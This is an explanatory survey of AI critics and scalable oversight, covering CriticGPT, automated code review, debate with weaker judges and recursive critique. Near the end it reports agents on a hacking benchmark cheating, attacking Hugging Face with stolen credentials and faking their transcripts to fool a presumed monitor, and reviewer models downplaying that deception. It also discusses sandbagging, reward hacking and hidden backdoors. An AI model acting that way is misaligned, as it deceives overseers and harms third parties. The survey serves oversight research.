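Yano and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop sampling that doesn't require known answers. After at least 32 samples, it fits two bell curves to the scores for a question and treats the curve with the higher average as the correct answers. It stops sampling if the other curve is wider and the estimated crossover has already passed. With the reward model that suffered most from over-optimisation, the rule improved accuracy on the affected problems and used fewer samples. It didn't improve accuracy where more samples kept helping.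 The rule can't prevent a decline that starts before the 32nd sample, and it can fail if wrong answers score higher on average than correct ones, because it then mistakes them for the correct ones.

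## Whether a critic helps a judge who could not check the work alone

In most of the systems described so far, the critic replaces the judge. It picks a candidate, and the user sees only the winner. A critic can instead advise the judge by explaining what is wrong with an output, leaving the decision to a person or another model.

The argument for using critics as advisers is that an objection can be much shorter than the output it concerns, and so easier to check. Someone who can't follow a 300-line program may still be able to run it on an input the critic suggests and see that the result is wrong. One of Saunders and colleagues' test tasks was to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. If a critic names a clause that an answer violates, the judge only has to check the three values in that clause, however long the formula is.

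A critic can show a judge that an output is wrong by raising a valid objection, but an output that draws no objections may still be wrong. Some objections are also as hard to assess as the original work. For example, Saunders and colleagues note that checking a criticism of a plan to solve climate change may mean answering a difficult economic question.

### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues trained a language model to criticize summaries and tested whether its critiques helped people find flaws. Each summary covered one aspect of a long text, such as the setting of a story. The participants listed as many flaws as they could find, reading only as much of the text as they needed. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

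The assisted group found about 50% more flaws in about the same time. They found flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for people working alone. Most of the extra flaws were minor, though the number of serious ones also rose.

People might have listed more flaws only because they accepted whatever the model suggested. To check this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a hidden flaw. Participants found the hidden flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The share of their criticisms that were valid, according to the summary's writer, barely changed (73% without help and 71% with it). People could also do the task unaided in about ten minutes, so the experiment mostly shows that critiques make people more thorough, not that they let people judge work beyond their ability.

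Saunders and colleagues worried that a model might detect flaws that its critiques leave out. To measure this, they had the model write two summaries and compared two ways of choosing the better one. The first used the model's estimate of whether each summary contained a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, and people judged how valid and serious the criticism was. If the first method picks better summaries, the model has information that its critiques don't convey.

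That was the result for summaries and the logical formulas, but not for addition or reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap didn't shrink as models got larger. But the hidden information doesn't have to be a specific flaw. For example, the model might recognize the style of a writer who often makes mistakes, which could help a selector but would be of little use to a reviewer.

### CriticGPT

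OpenAI researchers then applied the idea to code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that they trained to write critiques. The training needed examples where the researchers knew what a good critique should find, so they created them:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. They looked for bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.
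2. The contractors ranked several critiques of each altered program, knowing which bug the critiques should have found.
3. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to earn a high score from it.
4. In use, the system generated 28 samples per program and kept the critique with the best combination of score and number of passages flagged.

CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on bugs ChatGPT had made itself. The 63% figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, because CriticGPT was trained mostly on code with inserted bugs.

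One example shows both the value of the critiques and their main weakness. A program was supposed to open only files in the folder "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. A reader can confirm this in seconds, since "/safedir2" also begins with "/safedir". But CriticGPT also complained that the program opened files only for reading, which was hardly a fault.

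CriticGPT made trivial complaints and reported bugs that didn't exist much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones, and McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance between the two would help reviewers most.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques covered about as many of the serious problems as CriticGPT's did, with fewer false alarms. Contractors preferred them to critiques by unaided people 60% of the time. The people working with CriticGPT therefore mostly filtered its objections, as one would expect from the argument for advisers.

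The critic also found problems in work that people had already approved. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second reviewer read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 24% figure covers only answers that the critic had objected to, and reading an objection may itself lower a rating.

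McAleese and colleagues also found cases that count against Saunders and colleagues' worry, in which a written critique revealed a flaw that a score missed. They trained separate models only to estimate whether someone had inserted a bug in a program. On the 10% of programs where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics caught the bug about 54% of the time.

### When critiques did not help people choose

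Best-of-N sampling requires choosing between candidates, and early results on whether critics help with that choice were poor. In an experiment reported in an appendix to the CriticGPT paper, researchers sampled many solutions to hard competitive-programming problems and paired solutions that passed the tests with ones that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which solution in a pair was correct, without running any code. Those who also saw one critique of each solution did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

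The critics failed to spot the bugs in the wrong solutions. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critics had too little computation for the task. They had needed many samples to find a correct solution to problems this hard, but they drew only one critique per solution, from an early model and without the search over 28 samples. The result therefore shows that a critique made with little computation may be useless on a hard problem, but it doesn't show whether a more thorough critic would have helped.

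Saunders and colleagues had a similar difficulty when, before the experiment on finding flaws, they tried using critiques to help people compare two answers. They measured people's choices against the combined opinion of five people. Critiques written by people improved the choices significantly, but the model's critiques gave only small gains, within the margin of error.

Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily lead to better choices, because a critic can object to both candidates. Suppose it raises an objection to the wrong candidate with probability d, and a false but plausible objection to the correct one with probability f, independently. A judge who can't tell a good objection from a bad one might reject whichever candidate draws the only objection, and otherwise guess. The chance of choosing correctly is then

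1/2 + (d − f)/2

With d = 50% and f = 40%, the judge is right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. If the judge can check objections and discard the false ones, f no longer matters and the judge is right 75% of the time. In this model, a critic that raises many false alarms can still be valuable, but only to a judge who checks its objections.

Neither experiment tested a critic that compares the candidates. In the programming experiment, each critique covered a single solution, so nothing showed the reader where the two solutions differed.

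### Code review since 2025

Critics are now part of ordinary software work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's automated reviewer as a check on code that people no longer have time to review thoroughly. In a talk with the same title, Maja Trębacz (2025), who also worked on CriticGPT, reported that the reviewer reads every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. The reviewer works much better when it can read the whole repository than when it sees only the changed lines. CriticGPT was tested on short, isolated programs, so it had no repository to read.

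According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), the reviewer can also run code. It handles more than 100,000 changes a day from outside OpenAI. OpenAI accepted that it would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop trusting a reviewer that is often wrong. At OpenAI, developers change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

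That figure shows developers find many of the comments worth acting on. It doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer misses, and a developer may follow a comment without checking it. Trębacz named over-reliance by developers as a new risk, along with the possibility that models will learn to game the checks. The reviewer and the code generator also use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots.

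Meta has gone further and let an automated reviewer replace the human one for some changes. *RADAR at Meta* (2026) reports that the number of changes per developer had risen 51% while the time available for review stayed flat. The system reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. The merged changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of changes that people had reviewed. But the system considers risk when deciding what to merge, so its changes were probably safer to begin with.

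### When a weaker model judges a stronger one

Testing whether a critic helps a judge reach the right verdict requires knowing that verdict, and in deployment nobody knows it for every change. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on tasks with known answers. A stronger model, the proposer, answered a question. A second copy of that model, the critic, read the answer and agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the full debate, the proposer and critic also made two speeches each. The baseline was "consultancy", in which the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

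The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the model must work out a rule from examples of colored grids and apply it to a new grid. The judge always saw the whole problem and answer, so the critic had no hidden information to reveal.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge that accepts everything. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, that judge is 80% accurate without checking anything. The F1 score for one kind of verdict is

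F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For "correct" verdicts, the judge has 80 hits, 20 false alarms and no misses, which gives an F1 score of 0.89. For "incorrect" verdicts it has no hits, so the F1 score is 0. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, here 0.44.

In the results table, the scores for the critic alone and the judge alone follow from the error rates that Elasky and colleagues report. When working alone, the judge sees only the answer, without any speeches. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

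| Stronger model and judge | Task | Critic alone | Judge alone | Gain of debate over consultancy | Judge checked: consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.86 | 0.66 | +14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.90 | 0.74 | +14.0 points | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.74 | 0.62 | +15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
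| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.73 | 0.79 | +1.4 points | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.74 | 0.73 | −0.2 points | 67% / 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no clear difference in the last two. Where it helped, it mainly led judges to accept fewer wrong answers. With Gemini, for example, the share of cases in which the judge accepted a wrong answer fell from 18.3% to 8.3%, while the share in which it rejected a correct one stayed below 1%.

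The first condition for a gain is that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Being better at the task isn't enough. The larger gpt-oss model solved more programming problems than the smaller one but was worse at judging solutions. A common argument for critics is that models are better at checking answers than at producing them. This was true of the stronger model in every pairing, so it doesn't explain why only three pairings benefited.

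The second condition is that the judge checks the objection. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges checked less after reading a critic's argument and tended to summarize each side's arguments. Claude Opus labelled these behaviors in a sample of transcripts, and no person checked its labels, but a drop from 82% to 31% is too large to be sampling noise.

Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters. With gpt-oss, ignoring the critic was arguably sensible, since the critic was the worse judge. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score with a critic came within three points of the critic's own score, so copying the critic's verdict would have worked about as well. The results show that a weaker judge can use a good critic's knowledge, but not that it could protect itself against a critic that was trying to mislead it.

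The size of the gain also depended on the judge. For the first pairing, a simpler judge prompt cut the gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points, and replacing the judge with the 122B model cut it to 3.3. In both cases the debate score hardly changed and the consultancy score rose, partly because the original prompt's instruction to be suspicious of the proposer had led the smaller judge to reject correct answers.

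More text did not substitute for an independent view. In the two Qwen pairings, a second proposer that defended its own answer gave no significant gain in one and lowered the judge's score by 5.6 points in the other. Later speeches also added little. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's first response gave the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For the first pairing, the short version cost $0.021 per problem and the full version $0.059. Extra rounds may help more in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debates to reward a model during training, found that they helped more when the judge was weaker.

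### One objection checked, another ignored

Two cases from the programming problems show what checking involves. In the first, called "Construct a tree", a program receives two numbers, n and s, and must either build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s or report that no such tree exists. The size of a node's subtree is the number of nodes in it, including the node itself.

The root's subtree contains all n nodes, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one node, so the subtree sizes add up to at least n + (n − 1), or 2n − 1. The proposer's program instead used n as its lower limit for s.

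Without a critic, the Qwen judge accepted the program after tracing the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, all of which worked. The critic objected that the lower limit was wrong. The judge then derived the limit itself and tried n = 3 and s = 3. The smallest possible total for three nodes is 5, but the program answered "Yes" and built a tree whose sizes were 3, 1 and 1. The judge correctly rejected the program, and it only had to confirm a short argument and trace one small input, not solve the problem.

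The second case went wrong although the critic, gpt-oss-120B, was right that the program was wrong. The program set m to 1, doubled it while it was less than n, and printed 4m. The critic pointed to the input n = 0, for which the correct answer was 1. It said the program would print 0, but the program prints 4 because m stays at 1.

The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks. In the row for n = 0, it said the program had a special case that printed 1, but the code has no such line. It dismissed the critic's objection and accepted the program with a confidence of 0.99. Running the program on 0 would have immediately resolved the dispute and also revealed the critic's own mistake.

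Critics can also wrongly reject correct answers. They did so in at most 1.7% of the puzzles, but in 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming problems. Elasky and colleagues think this is because a puzzle's examples quickly show when a rule is false, while a faulty account of what a program does can look convincing to a judge that doesn't run it. One critic traced a correct program but left out a step that reduced a counter, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace.

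### Weak critics for strong models

In all these experiments the critic was either trained for the job or at least as capable as the judge. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* whether a critic can be useful when it is weaker than the model it criticizes. Such a critic may be unable to solve the task or judge an answer, but it might still notice a missing condition or an unchecked special case. The strong model then uses the comment to revise its answer.

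Qwen3-8B solved 71.7% of 60 competition mathematics problems alone. It solved 75.0%, or two more problems, after revising its answers with comments from Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 40.0% itself. With a different pair of models, the gain was 1.5 points on graduate-level science questions and 10.5 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

Part of this gain may come from the second attempt and not from the criticism, because the comparison was with a single answer by the strong model, not with a revision made without comments. When Jin and colleagues deliberately reused comments that had spoiled a correct answer elsewhere, the strong model still scored 68.3% on IFEval, compared with 61.6% for a single answer and 72.1% with ordinary comments. The quality of the comments clearly mattered, but even with bad comments the model had a second chance to reread the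 instructions.

Their training method, on-policy critique distillation (OPCD), aims to make the improvement permanent:

1. The strong model answers each question several times, and the weak model comments on each answer.
2. The strong model revises its answers. The system keeps a comment only if the revised answer is correct and the comment is relevant and useful.
3. The strong model reads its original answer together with the comment, and the system records the probabilities it gives to each possible next token.
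4. Training adjusts the model to give similar probabilities without seeing the comment.
5. The updated model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

OPCD raised average accuracy on IFEval from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% after the last round. Step 2 of the method also requires known answers to determine which of the weak model's advice to trust. Without them, someone would still have to judge whether a revision was an improvement.

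### What a reviewer needs from a comparative critic

A critic that has compared several candidates could give a reviewer three things: its choice, the difference that decided it, and a way to test that difference. Take the two patches for the `unique` function, where A sorts the values and B keeps them in order of first appearance. A useful report would read:

- **Choice:** patch B.
- **Decisive difference:** A sorts the values, but the bug report asks for their original order.
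- **Test:** run both patches on [3, 1, 3]. A returns [1, 3] and B returns [3, 1].

A reviewer can confirm this in a minute without reading either patch in full. Scores of 0.9 for B and 0.7 for A would support the same choice but give the reviewer nothing to check. A general critique of each patch might mention the sorting among several comments about style and naming, leaving the reviewer to work out which mattered.

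Elasky and colleagues make recommendations along the same lines. They would reward critics for objections that a judge can prove false, such as a minimal counterexample, and would have critics state which assumption would change the verdict. Before deciding, judges could name the one check that best distinguishes the two positions. Critics should also be free to agree. For a comparative critic, this would mean being free to report no important difference, since it may invent a decisive one if the reviewer always expects it.

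It is less clear how much of the critic's opinion to show. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. It made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its explanation, confidence and verdict. Showing only the search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. This suggests giving the reviewer the difference and the test first, and the critic's choice only after the reviewer has run the test. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), a small study of AI assistance in reviewing scientific papers, also leaves open how critiques can support readers without anchoring their judgement.

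Like any comparison, the report can't reveal mistakes that both patches share. A reviewer who has just confirmed that B is better than A may also conclude too quickly that B is correct. The critic could reduce this risk by listing separately what it has and hasn't checked about B.

A team can check whether its reviewers benefit from such reports before relying on them. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a plain-language account by Elasky and colleagues, recommends starting with a small set of tasks with known answers. The team would first measure whether the critic is more accurate than the judge alone, then read some of the judge's verdicts to see whether it tested the critic's claims or only paraphrased them. If the reviewers are human, the team could record how often they ran the suggested test.

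## Whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones

Nearly all experiments on critics use tasks with tests or known answers, because researchers need them to check whether the critic chose well. People need help with oversight mainly on tasks without them, such as assessing a legal argument, a research plan or an investigation of what an AI system did. Doubters say the evidence therefore comes from the wrong tasks. Even the debates in which a critic helped a weaker judge were about programs and puzzles with known solutions.

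They argue that the problem is more than a shortage of data. Tasks with known answers tend to be short and self-contained, and a mistake in them usually changes the result, whereas a mistake in a research plan may have no visible effect for years. A critic could learn to spot signs of a wrong result, such as a total that doesn't add up, and find none in a flawed plan. Its failure would also be hard to notice, since nobody would have answers to check it against.

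The few results on transfer are mixed. A small selector trained on mathematics did nearly as well on code as one trained on code. But critics trained only on software benchmarks did no better than guessing at predicting whether real projects would keep an agent's work. The second result is more worrying, because going from benchmarks to real software is a smaller step than going from software to legal arguments.

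### What a critic learns from without an answer key

A critic for uncheckable work still needs labels to train on, and each source of labels has its own errors.

| Source of labels | What the critic learns to predict | Errors that come with it |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | Whether a reviewer would approve | Flaws that reviewers overlook count as good work |
| Later outcomes, such as whether a project kept the code | What lasted | Unnoticed bugs count as successes, and other people's repairs count in the agent's favor |
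| Rubrics (lists of features to look for) | Whether the output has the listed features | Flaws missing from the list don't count, and whoever marks the rubric can misread the output |
| Another model's verdicts | What that model would decide | The critic inherits the other model's blind spots |
| Planted flaws | Whether someone inserted a flaw of this kind | Natural flaws may look different |

Suppose human reviewers rate 1,000 legal memos, of which 700 are sound, 150 have an obvious flaw and 150 have a subtle one. They approve all the sound memos, 30 of those with an obvious flaw and 120 of those with a subtle one. A critic that learned to predict these ratings perfectly would approve the same 850 memos and score 100% against the ratings, although 150 of the approved memos are flawed. Subtle flaws account for half of all flawed memos but 80% of the flawed memos that are approved. Searching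 many candidates for ones this critic approves would favor subtle flaws even more.

Planting flaws avoids this problem, but a critic trained and tested on planted flaws can look better than it is, as CriticGPT did on inserted bugs.

### Proof as a middle case

Mathematical proof lies between the checkable and the uncheckable. A program can compare a final answer with the right one, but a right answer doesn't show that the reasoning was valid. A student who cancels the 6s in 16/64 gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid step. Language models also reach right answers through invalid reasoning. Many theorems have no final answer to compare. A proof assistant can check a proof written in a formal language, but mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary prose.

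In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a critic for such prose proofs as part of its model DeepSeekMath-V2. Experts gave proofs a score of 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they were sound but left out minor details, and 0 if they were fundamentally wrong. The critic wrote an analysis of each proof and earned a reward for matching the experts' score. But it could still earn the reward if it gave a bad proof the right score and cited flaws that weren't there. So DeepSeek trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws cited in an analysis were real and justified the score. Adding the meta-verifier's judgement to the reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's scores stayed equally accurate.

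The meta-verifier also supplied those quality ratings, so they are not an independent test. Still, the result shows that a critic can learn to score accurately without learning to give true reasons.

DeepSeek later used the critic and the meta-verifier to label new proofs, based on many readings of each proof. This removes the need for expert scores, but if a flaw goes unnoticed in every reading, the proof is labeled correct.

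### Testing whether critics find the real error

The same distinction matters outside mathematics. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long solutions to difficult questions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language with a grammar based on logic. Experts confirmed which solutions were sound and marked the errors in the others. Models made some of these errors by mistake, experts wrote others, and models instructed to insert a flaw produced the rest, which people then reviewed.

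The critic, an ordinary model without special training, first decides whether a solution is correct or flawed. If the solution is flawed, the critic must also name the error that the experts marked. The verdict scores in the table are F1 scores for correct solutions, and the other figures are the share of flawed items where the critic named the right error. In law, surgery and Lojban, critics judged single sentences. The best model isn't always the same one.

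| Material | Verdict: best model | Verdict: human experts | Error named: best model | Error named: human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| US law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | – | 69% | – |
| University mathematics | 0.87 | – | 87% | – |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
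| The same, with a right verdict but wrong reasons | – | – | 40% | 26% |

These figures count against the strongest form of the doubters' case, because the best models were good at finding errors in law and medicine, where no program can check the answer. But the human figures are less impressive than they look, since those for the medical exam questions come from one clinician working alone.

The last row is the hardest test. Each argument in it has the right verdict on whether a program works but is wrong about the program's errors. The best model found the flaw in the argument only 40% of the time. People did worse, and they often disagreed with one another, so some of these cases may be ambiguous. But a reviewer faces the same problem when a critic's report has a correct verdict and a mistaken explanation, and neither models nor people are good at noticing the mistake.

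Skill in one field was also a poor guide to skill in another. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini was good at naming errors in science solutions but did very poorly on law, although the law set has only 40 solutions. GPT-4o was about as good as o3-mini at verdicts on science solutions but worse at naming the errors. A developer who had tested only verdicts, or only science, would have chosen the wrong critic for law.

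A further result supports reading candidates side by side. Recchia and colleagues gave o3, another OpenAI model, both the correct and the flawed solution, labelled as such. It named the same first error as the people who prepared the solutions in 79% of the science cases and 91% of the mathematics cases. The best model that saw only the flawed solution did so in 69% and 87%. In practice nobody can label the correct candidate, so a critic comparing two unlabelled solutions would probably gain less.

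The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A Claude model decided whether each named error matched the experts' description, which could favor some ways of describing errors over others.

### Whether judging a critique is easier than judging the work

If people can't judge a piece of work, perhaps they can judge a critique of it. And if the critique is also too hard, they might judge a critique of the critique. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this idea, first with people alone. The procedure has three levels:

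1. Two people answer a multiple-choice question and write out their reasoning.
2. Two others each read both answers, compare them and give their own answer with reasons.
3. Another person reads the question, the answers and both critiques, and gives a final answer.

The 32 participants had university degrees, and each of the five tests had 64 questions. On school mathematics, people answering alone were right 66% of the time. Accuracy was 83% for people who had read two answers and 91% for those who had also read two critiques. People took about the same time in all three cases.

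Part of this gain comes from combining several people's work, since a final answer at the third level depends on five people. Wen and colleagues therefore compared third-level answers with votes that took a similar amount of effort.

| Test | Vote over answers | Vote over critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| School mathematics | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
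| Chinese reading | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |
| Average | 75.8% | 78.8% | 80.3% |

Critiques of critiques beat a vote over critiques by an average of 1.6 points, or about one question in 64, and most of this gain comes from mathematics. The results therefore support having people compare answers, but give little evidence that judging critiques is even easier than comparing answers.

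In a second experiment, AI models wrote the answers and critiques, on questions the models answered more accurately than the participants did. On hard mathematics questions, people working alone were right 44% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 63%. People who read two of the model's answers reached 69%, and those who also read two of its critiques reached 70%, so both groups were more accurate than the model. Adding another level of critique lowered people's accuracy in three of the four settings.

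The choice of questions may have helped. Wen and colleagues left out every question that a model always got right or always got wrong. Leaving out the questions it always got wrong removes the cases that skeptics worry about most, where the model has a firm misconception and makes the same mistake in all its answers and critiques.

A third experiment used AI at every level. The critics were two small models, working on questions they answered correctly at least once but less than 70% of the time. A critic could reject both answers and give its own.

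| What the critic read | Gemma2 9B right | Qwen2.5 14B right |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct answers | 64.3% | 98.4% |
| One correct and one wrong answer | 42.3% | 55.5% |
| Two wrong answers | 13.6% | 1.1% |

Given two wrong answers, Qwen almost never found the right one, although it could sometimes answer each of these questions correctly. Further levels of critique didn't help. Gemma's success rate with two wrong answers fell from 13.6% to 4.8% for critiques of critiques, and to 2.7% one level higher. These are small, old models that weren't trained as critics, but a stronger critic from the same family as the generator could have the same weakness where the two share a misconception.

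### Outputs that are made to look right

Most wrong outputs in these experiments were ordinary mistakes. But when a task can't be checked, a generator earns the same reward for convincing the reviewer as for solving the problem, so it may also produce wrong outputs that are suited to passing review, even without planning to deceive anyone. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that developers in effect train models to convince people that a problem is solved, and reports that agents routinely tried to cheat on the hardest evaluation tasks.

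Choosing the best of several outputs gives little protection against flaws the critic can't detect. Suppose 5% of a generator's programs contain a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to get in, that the critic can't see. If these programs look no better or worse than the others, choosing the best of 8 returns one 5% of the time, the same as taking a single sample. If they look better to the critic than all the others, it chooses one whenever one is present, which happens 34% of the time with 8 programs and 96% of the time with 64. If every program has the backdoor, the critic can only choose one that has it. Because a comparison shows only which output looked best to the critic, assurance of safety requires a separate check that can reject all of them.

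A critic from the generator's own family adds to the risk because related models tend to share errors. Also, if training has given the generator a tendency to hide certain things, a closely related critic may tend to excuse them. A critic from another developer reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

In July 2026, AI agents worked hard to fool a critic that didn't exist, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a particular vulnerability and retrieve a secret string called a flag. An estimated 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages in a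 shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the benchmark scored its tasks.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had concluded from the benchmark's paper that a model would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the calculated flag would have earned full marks.

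The agents therefore looked for ways to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. They developed one working technique, which made a transcript show a different command from the one the agent had run. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contain such fakes. All the fakes it found were small tests and easy to spot.

This was an unusual setting, because the tasks involved hacking, many were impossible, and some safeguards were turned off. But it weakens the assumption that the trajectories critics read are true records. Test logs and command histories are better evidence if a separate system writes them where the agent can't change them.

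### AI reviewers on a case with no answer key

The investigation also shows how AI reviewers perform when people can't read the material themselves. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts to 10,000 novels, which would take one person 27 years to read at one a day. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading for the investigators, and each agent often directed many others. The work used about $400,000 in computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

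The reviewers were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The reports were hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings.

The reviewers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The first reviewer didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second reviewer, checking the first, concluded that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval "from the board", which was the message board where the agents were coordinating the attack.

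The second review made the account worse because the second reviewer had the same tendency as the first, but more strongly. This is a real example of the danger of asking a model to check the judgement of its own family. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found no case of a reviewer lying, but couldn't rule it out and wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

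The investigators could check the reviewers' work where they had hard data. OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions, which the investigators used to test a method for estimating the times of all the others. They also traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that sent them, to estimate how much of the activity their transcripts covered. They had no comparable check for summaries of what an agent was trying to do, so they had to read passages themselves, which were hard to understand without a lot of context.

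METR believes that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It also believes the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Albergotti reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, half-jokingly called it a "slop-vestigation".

GPT-5.6 Sol was summarizing transcripts rather than choosing among candidates, and it had only been prompted for the job, so the case isn't a direct test of trained critics. Better prompts helped somewhat, and training might help more. But nobody has a complete and correct account of the incident to train a critic on, and the investigators know only about the errors they happened to catch.

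### Irving, Yudkowsky and arguments that nobody can check

Researchers disagree about whether such problems are solvable. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) covers a 90-minute debate on scalable oversight between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving in August 2026. Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, said he does not expect current human institutions, or anything close to them, to be able to align superhuman AI. Irving, the chief scientist of the organization Resolution and one of the people who first proposed debate as an oversight method, signalled strong disagreement.

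The disagreement matters for critics because they are useful for oversight only if people can build ones that work on systems more capable than humans. If Yudkowsky is right, good results on today's tasks are weak evidence that people can do this. Irving's position allows that methods such as debate might make it possible, but he doesn't think existing experiments have shown that they do.

Irving's main concern is with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that nobody can locate. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and each has an independent 99% chance of being sound. The whole argument has only a 37% chance of being sound, but a critic that examines any single step will find nothing obviously wrong with it. The critic may rightly doubt the conclusion but be unable to give a judge a specific objection. Irving has written that experiments on scalable oversight have been too small or too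 weak to detect this problem. He wants more experiments with human participants, and datasets designed to bring out such arguments.

A critic may also detect more than its critiques convey, as Saunders and colleagues found with summaries. In an earlier, longer version of their paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that must convince a judge which word is most likely to come next in a document. The model may rate one word most likely because of many small statistical patterns that it can't explain. If another word is easier to defend, training the model to win debates may teach it to argue for that one. Similarly, a critic rewarded for persuasive objections could learn to report the flaw that is easiest to explain instead of the most important one.

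### Learning from experiments on the generator

Another proposal tries to create labels where none seem to exist. *Foundation Models for Oversight*, from the research organization Transluce, describes it, as does Jacob Steinhardt's September 2026 talk, *Oversight Foundation Models*. Researchers would run a very large number of experiments on the model under oversight and train a second model, the overseer, to predict the results, instead of asking whether one output is good.

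Suppose the question is when a model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately does worse than it could. One experiment would work like this:

1. A program starts with a description of a kind of task, such as coding tasks of moderate difficulty, and has a language model write 20 examples.
2. The model under oversight attempts each task twice, once with a label saying that it is a safety evaluation and once without.
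3. A judge model rates the skill of every answer from 0 to 10.
4. The program records whether the average rating was more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

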